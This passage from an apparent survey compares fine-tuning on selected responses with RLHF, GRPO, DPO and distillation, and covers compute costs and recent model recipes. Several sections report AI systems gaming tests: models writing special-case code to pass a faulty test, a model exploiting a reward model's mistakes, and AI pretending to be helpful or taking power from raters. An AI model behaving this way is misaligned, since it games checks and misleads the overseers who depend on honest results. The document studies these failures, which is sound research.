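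Even a perfect filter may not be enough. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) describes an experiment with programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A model could pass that test only by writing a special exception for it, which counted as cheating. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then kept only honest solutions, checked many by hand, and fine-tuned the same model on the remaining 146.

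Training on only honest solutions made the model cheat less when the examples included the instruction to cheat, but more when they omitted it. The reasoning written before the solutions probably explains much of the increase. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and about a third included an intention to pass them, so the model learned to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to.

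The effect varied by model. The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini cheat less, probably because those two already cheated so often. Every model tested still cheated more when the instruction was left out than when it was kept in. The researchers did not try training on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. They think this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

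Still, the set-up resembles common practice. STaR, for example, also removes its hints before training. Reinforcement learning would reinforce the same suspect reasoning if the reward depended only on correct answers, so this weakness comes from judging only outcomes.

Filtered data may also pass on traits that nobody can see in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 by Cloud and colleagues, who prompted a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes showed a preference for cats too. No filter that reads the text could have caught this. The 2026 paper disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a memory-saving training method. If the effect also occurs in ordinary training, it matters most when the selected responses come from another model, as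 they may have in FeedME, because a model trained on its own samples already has whatever traits they carry.

### Does a fine-tuned model still behave as a predictor?

Much of the debate over safety concerns future models, for which a flawed score could have far worse results than flattery. *Conditioning Predictive Models* starts from the idea that a pretrained language model may be a predictor of the world. Such a model would use some picture of how text comes about to predict what text is likely to come next. A prompt then serves as evidence, so if it looks like the start of a careful scientific paper, the model predicts what a careful scientist would write.

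In *Interactions with other approaches*, a part of the same work, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues ask whether a model is still a predictor after RLHF. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that it is, and that it now predicts text on the assumption that the text will score well. Alternatively, training may have produced something else, such as an agent that pursues its own goals. A predictor would be easier to reason about, since developers could ask what kind of author it is predicting.

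The Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty supports the hypothesis only when training reaches the optimum with a suitable penalty. One reader of Hubinger and colleagues suspected that the penalties used in practice are far too weak, as if the model had seen each piece of feedback 50 times. This comparison fits the formula, in which dividing the penalty's weight $\beta$ by 50 has the same effect as repeating the evidence 50 times.

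Even if the hypothesis is true, the evidence can be ambiguous. High helpfulness scores are consistent with both a very helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful, and the two could behave very differently on new prompts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the reward, or using the logarithm of the estimated probability that a response has the desired property, so that the update corresponds to a clear condition. They also see some promise in a form of conditional training, because it lets developers ask for a moderately high reward instead of the highest possible one.

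They don't think selection avoids these problems. They think fine-tuning on high-reward samples, as in FeedME, is probably "essentially the same as just doing the RL update directly". They also think training on a model's own outputs could teach it to predict what an AI would write instead of what a person would, which they consider more dangerous. This worry applies to most of the selection methods described here and to reinforcement learning.

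The measurements give the hypothesis mixed support. Kirk and colleagues' finding that a stronger KL penalty reduced variety counts against it, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves point to mode collapse as a sign that real training misses the theoretical target. The experiment with honest solutions fits the hypothesis better, because a text that keeps discussing the tests, with no instruction to do so, is evidence of an author who cares about passing them. But the result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that training strengthens whatever reasoning appears in the examples.

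### Does reinforcement learning break useful correlations?

Davidad (the researcher David Dalrymple) gave a more specific reason to prefer filtering in reply to Shlegeris's post:

1. People's feedback is wrong in systematic ways. They prefer an impressive but invented answer to "I don't know".
2. In ordinary text, the features that impress people tend to go together with the features they really want. Well-reasoned writing is more often true, and a pretrained model reproduces this correlation.
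3. Reinforcement learning changes the model to produce the impressive features directly, and so breaks the correlation.
4. Filtering only chooses among texts the model already writes, so the correlation survives.

Sam Marks, another commenter, built a toy model of this with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. In it, an output mixes three components. The first makes the output both true and persuasive, the second only true, and the third only persuasive. People can measure persuasiveness but not truth. Suppose, for illustration, that the components have equal weight and a standard deviation of 1, and that their average strength is 1 for the first two and 2 for the third.

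| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Filtering for a persuasiveness of 2 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Reinforcement learning on the weights, no KL penalty | 2.00 | 0 |

Filtering picks outputs in which the first component happened to be strong, so truthfulness rises too. Reinforcement learning puts all the weight on the component that most easily increases persuasiveness, and truthfulness disappears. The drawback of filtering is that best-of-n would need 30 to 40 samples per answer to reach the same persuasiveness.

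In this toy model, fine-tuning on selected responses keeps some, but not all, of filtering's advantage. The filter only picks outputs, while fine-tuning has to train the model to produce them, and the model can't reproduce them just by changing its three weights. If it matches their averages as closely as those weights allow, its persuasiveness is about 1.42 and its truth about 0.58. The result is slightly less truthful than the original model but far better than the outcome of reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning imitates the whole response, including features nobody measured.

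Shlegeris replied that, with a KL penalty, reinforcement learning makes approved answers more likely in proportion to their original probabilities, which should break correlations no more than best-of-n does. How the score relates to what people really want would then determine which method is worse at a given score. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, added that with a KL penalty the toy model's problem arises only because the model cannot represent the ideal distribution. Marks also doubted that the example explains real over-optimisation, since that happens with best-of-n too.

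Another commenter, Erik Jenner, suspected that filtering seems safe mainly because nobody filters very hard. Reinforcement learning often moves a model by 30 units of KL divergence or more, according to LawrenceC, and best-of-n would need around ten trillion samples to move it that far. Filtering that strong might well fail too.

Gao and colleagues' results partly count against davidad's third step. If PPO broke correlations that best-of-n preserves, it should have had a lower gold reward at the same proxy reward. It did early in training, but its gold reward later peaked higher than best-of-n's. WebGPT's human judges preferred best-of-64 to reinforcement learning, which fits davidad's view, but best-of-64 also used far more compute per answer.

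Davidad replied to the evidence from Gao and colleagues that their gold reward stands in for a rater's quick verdict, while davidad's worry is the difference between that verdict and what a group of experts would conclude after unlimited time. Gao and colleagues list the same gap as the main limitation of their study. A direct test would need to compare models trained by each method to the same approval rate, using questions on which ordinary raters are often fooled but experts know the answer.

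### Prediction as an alternative to rewards

Roger Dearnaley prefers training by ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning because the outcome is more stable and easier to foresee. Dearnaley also proposes applying the reward to the pretraining text, or to samples from people or weaker models, instead of to the model's own output. A very capable model would then have no opportunity to persuade its raters. This method needs more feedback, because much of the feedback concerns text unlike anything the model would write.

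This argument supports scoring existing text, as conditional training during pretraining does. It gives much less support to fine-tuning a model on its own selected responses, because raters read those responses and a persuasive falsehood can get into the training data. The results of SFT can also be hard to predict. For example, training on honest solutions can increase cheating, and a 1.2% share of bad examples can have little effect until a later stage of training.

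Christiano has argued that most of the changes critics blame on reinforcement learning, such as the loss of variety, had already appeared with supervised fine-tuning. The main example of mode collapse, text-davinci-002, supports this because its last stage of training was supervised fine-tuning. Christiano also doubts that predicting internet text has some safety property that predicting good demonstrations lacks. Any method of getting useful work from a model, even a clever prompt, has to move it away from typical internet text.

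Christiano still sees dangers in RLHF, mainly that training selects for actions that earn a high reward, and a capable enough AI might earn it in ways that take power away from people. Christiano also expects models trained with RLHF to try to produce whatever people rate highly, even if that means driving the raters insane.

Switching to repeated selection would not remove this danger, because it also trains a model for high scores. It might slow the process, as one round of expert iteration did in AlpacaFarm, but developers who wanted the performance of reinforcement learning would have to add rounds until the pressure toward high scores was similar. The Countdown puzzles would be a good way to test this. Khalifa and colleagues showed that GRPO can turn a rare cheat into the usual answer, but they did not try repeated selection with the same flawed test.

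## What does each method cost, and which do developers use?

Fine-tuning on selected responses (selection, for short) can take more compute than reported, because the figure for an SFT run often leaves out the sampling that produced its data. *Glasseek* (2026), which describes training a search agent with nine billion parameters, reports about 240 GPU-hours for SFT and 1,536 for reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning figure includes the time the model spent attempting the tasks, while the SFT figure covers only training on existing examples.

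### Models in memory

PPO trains two models, the policy and the value function, and runs two more without training them, the reward model and the reference model. Suppose each has seven billion parameters, and each parameter takes 16 bytes in a model being trained and 2 bytes otherwise. Excluding working memory, PPO then needs about 252 gigabytes, while SFT on selected responses needs 112.

GRPO with a verifier needs only 126, because it has no value function or reward model. So developers can get most of the memory savings that selection offers over PPO by switching to GRPO, without giving up reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the resources a value function requires as one reason for using GRPO.

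### One budget of 160,000 responses

We can compare the methods on 10,000 prompts with 16 responses each. In one round of selection, the starting model writes all 160,000 responses, and the developers run SFT on the best response to each prompt. With DeepSeek's settings, GRPO would generate new responses 8,192 at a time and use 512 for each update.

| | Selection, one round | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
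| Responses sampled and scored | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Responses in one training pass | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Updates in one pass | 78 (in batches of 128) | about 312 |
| Times the sampling model changes | 0 | about 19 |

With these settings, GRPO resembles 20 small rounds of selection that also train on the rejected responses.

Sampling is slow because the model writes one token at a time, whereas training processes all the tokens of a finished response together. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) cites measurements in which sampling took about 70% to over 90% of the time in a reinforcement learning step. In an example from *RollPacker* (2025) that used a language model as the judge, sampling took 71% of the time, scoring 7% and training 22%.

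If the GRPO run uses 100 units of compute divided this way, selection uses the same 78 units for sampling and scoring. Training on a sixteenth of the responses adds 1.4 units per pass, so three passes bring the total to about 82. Selection therefore uses 18% less compute than GRPO, a much smaller gap than the twelvefold difference between InstructGPT's SFT and its reinforcement learning.

The time saved is smaller when responses are longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that sampling took 91% of the time for a mathematics model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, so even removing the training step entirely would save at most 9%. Developers also save less if they keep every correct answer. If half the answers are correct, two passes over them involve as much training as GRPO.

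Selection makes better use of the hardware. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the update must wait for the longest response in the batch. *History Rhymes* describes one step in which the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the sampling phase. With selection, that GPU could start on the next prompt. Asynchronous reinforcement learning recovers some of this time by using slightly out-of-date samples.

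A run of 312 steps is short by recent standards. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 330 seconds per PPO step for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, so 312 steps would take about 29 hours. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 steps of the same size. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses.

### Labels, tuning and reuse

Using a reward model to select responses doesn't reduce the need for human labels. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, compared with 27,540 written demonstrations. It had to keep collecting new comparisons, even while it was using selection alone, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's responses change. Neither method needs preference labels if a verifier can check the responses.

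Selection is usually easier to tune, as the months spent tuning PPO in the SuperHF experiments suggest. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports that long reinforcement learning runs became unstable at a high learning rate, and that the developers added short SFT stages to stabilise them. But with selection, some of the effort goes into preparing the data instead. For Llama 3, Meta had to remove responses with too many emojis and exclamation marks and limit the number containing apologies.

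Selection saves the most when developers store scored responses and use them to train many models, because reinforcement learning needs new responses from each model. If seven models of the same size shared the 160,000 responses above, selection would take about 107 units in total, compared with 700 for seven GRPO runs. Meta did something similar with Llama 2, sampling only from the largest model and training the smaller ones on its selected responses. However, training models on responses they didn't write can cause more forgetting.

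### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning for the first four versions of Llama 2's chat model, then ran PPO on the resulting model. *Llama 2* describes the two methods as differing mainly in breadth, because rejection sampling tries many responses to each prompt, and in depth, because PPO samples from a model that changes after every update.

Before any PPO, the third version already beat ChatGPT on helpfulness and safety when scored by Meta's own reward models. The latest version won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT when GPT-4 was the judge. The judges differ, and later versions also had newer preference data, so these results don't show how much PPO added.

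The third version, which Meta had trained only on samples from the second, also got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions, which is another use for stored responses.

For Llama 3, Meta dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Train a reward model on human comparisons.
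2. Sample 10 to 30 responses per prompt and keep the one with the highest score.
3. Run SFT on these responses and other data.
4. Run DPO on recent comparisons.

Meta found that DPO needed less compute than PPO and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta also added a small SFT term for the preferred response to the DPO loss, partly to stop that response's probability from falling. The responses in each round were shaped by DPO as well as selection, because they usually came from the best model of the previous round, which had already been through DPO.

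### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone. The model reasoned well, but its answers mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek then trained R1 in four stages and published scores after each one, including AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate described earlier.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
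|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | SFT on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and preferences | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

The third stage is the most useful for comparing the methods. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from Dev2 and kept those that were correct and readable, which produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added 200,000 examples on other subjects and ran SFT on the original pretrained model with the combined set. The resulting model, Dev3, scored slightly higher than Dev2 on mathematics and programming contests, although it had never been through reinforcement learning.

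SFT reproduced much of what reinforcement learning had achieved but, as with text-davinci-002, this doesn't show that selection alone could have done so. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME was 15.6% at the start of training, so the pretrained model could not have supplied the same solutions with as little compute. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that even the first-stage examples included R1-Zero's output, which people had filtered and corrected.

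DeepSeek's accounts show how easily this compute can be missed. Creating the SFT data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, while training R1-Zero took 101,000 and training R1 took another 41,000. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models by SFT alone, which benefited from the earlier reinforcement learning without repeating it.

The final stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points, much more than it raised any mathematics or programming score. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning greatly improves results on human-style preferences even after a large round of selection, but DeepSeek did not test whether another round of selection would have done as well. DeepSeek also trained its helpfulness reward model on a language model's judgements, and AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge, so people might have seen a smaller improvement. DeepSeek used the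 preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. DeepSeek's six smaller models learned from stored text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses itself, and at every token the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses several teachers $\pi_{E_i}$ with weights $w_i$:

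$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

This combines fresh samples, as in reinforcement learning, with feedback on every token, as in SFT. If a single teacher were the optimal RLHF policy $\pi^*$, distilling it this way would also optimize exactly the same objective as RLHF, without a reward model.

On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning once a good teacher model exists. In an experiment from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), both methods started from the same eight-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 in 1,800. The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include training the teacher.

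Developers also use the method to merge several models. Training one model on mathematics, programming and other tasks together can improve one skill while weakening another, so they use reinforcement learning to train a specialist for each subject, then distil the specialists into one student. *MOPD* (2026), by Ma, Wei and colleagues at Xiaomi, compares this with reinforcement learning on all subjects together, reinforcement learning on one subject after another, off-policy fine-tuning, and combining the specialists' parameters directly. Distillation beat the next-best method by 5.5 points on a normalised scale and closed 91% to 95% of the gap between the student and its teachers.

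The teachers also limit what the student can learn, so *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) adds a stage of reinforcement learning after distillation, with rewards that don't depend on any teacher.

### Recipes in 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes training specialist models and then distilling them as a growing but not universal pattern. The table combines its summaries with details from *DeepSeek-V4*, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

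| Model | Main stages |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT and GRPO for each specialist, then on-policy distillation from more than ten of them |
| Solar Open 2 | SFT, reinforcement learning, twelve specialists, on-policy distillation |
| Step 3.5 Flash | SFT, specialists trained with reinforcement learning, distillation, more reinforcement learning |
| Beam | Two specialists, each with a short SFT stage and then reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation |
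| Kimi K2.5 | SFT, then reinforcement learning on text and images together |
| GLM-5 | SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general tasks, with distillation across stages |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Three specialists trained with reinforcement learning, SFT on their outputs, more reinforcement learning |

All seven recipes combine SFT or distillation with reinforcement learning. SFT often has a narrower role than in InstructGPT. For Beam, it mainly teaches the model the format of responses and tool calls and some initial reasoning habits, while reinforcement learning develops the model's abilities.

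For *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI avoided distillation from other companies' models and began reinforcement learning with a model that had seen no reasoning traces. The developers argue that abilities a model gains by imitation are less robust in long training runs. They still used SFT to combine their own specialist models, so they object to copying outside models rather than to supervised training.

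Classic RLHF has a smaller role in some of these recipes. For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek-V4 uses the language model itself to judge responses against written criteria, instead of a reward model that gives a single score. Reinforcement learning trains the model both to answer and to judge, which requires few human annotations. Finbarr Timbers notes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that DPO is also becoming less common, because most leading developers now include preferences in the reward for reinforcement learning.

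These choices are weak evidence about which method works better. A list of stages doesn't show what each one contributed, and developers choose methods partly because they suit their hardware and let separate teams work in parallel. Most of the recipes come from companies that release their models' weights, so they may not reflect what the largest closed laboratories do.

Some developers train reasoning models by SFT alone. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists several projects, including OpenThoughts and Open-R1, that use from about 10,000 to more than a million examples from a teacher model, often filtered by answer checks or program tests. When the teacher is a model like DeepSeek-R1, the student needs no reinforcement learning, but its training data still depends on the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher.
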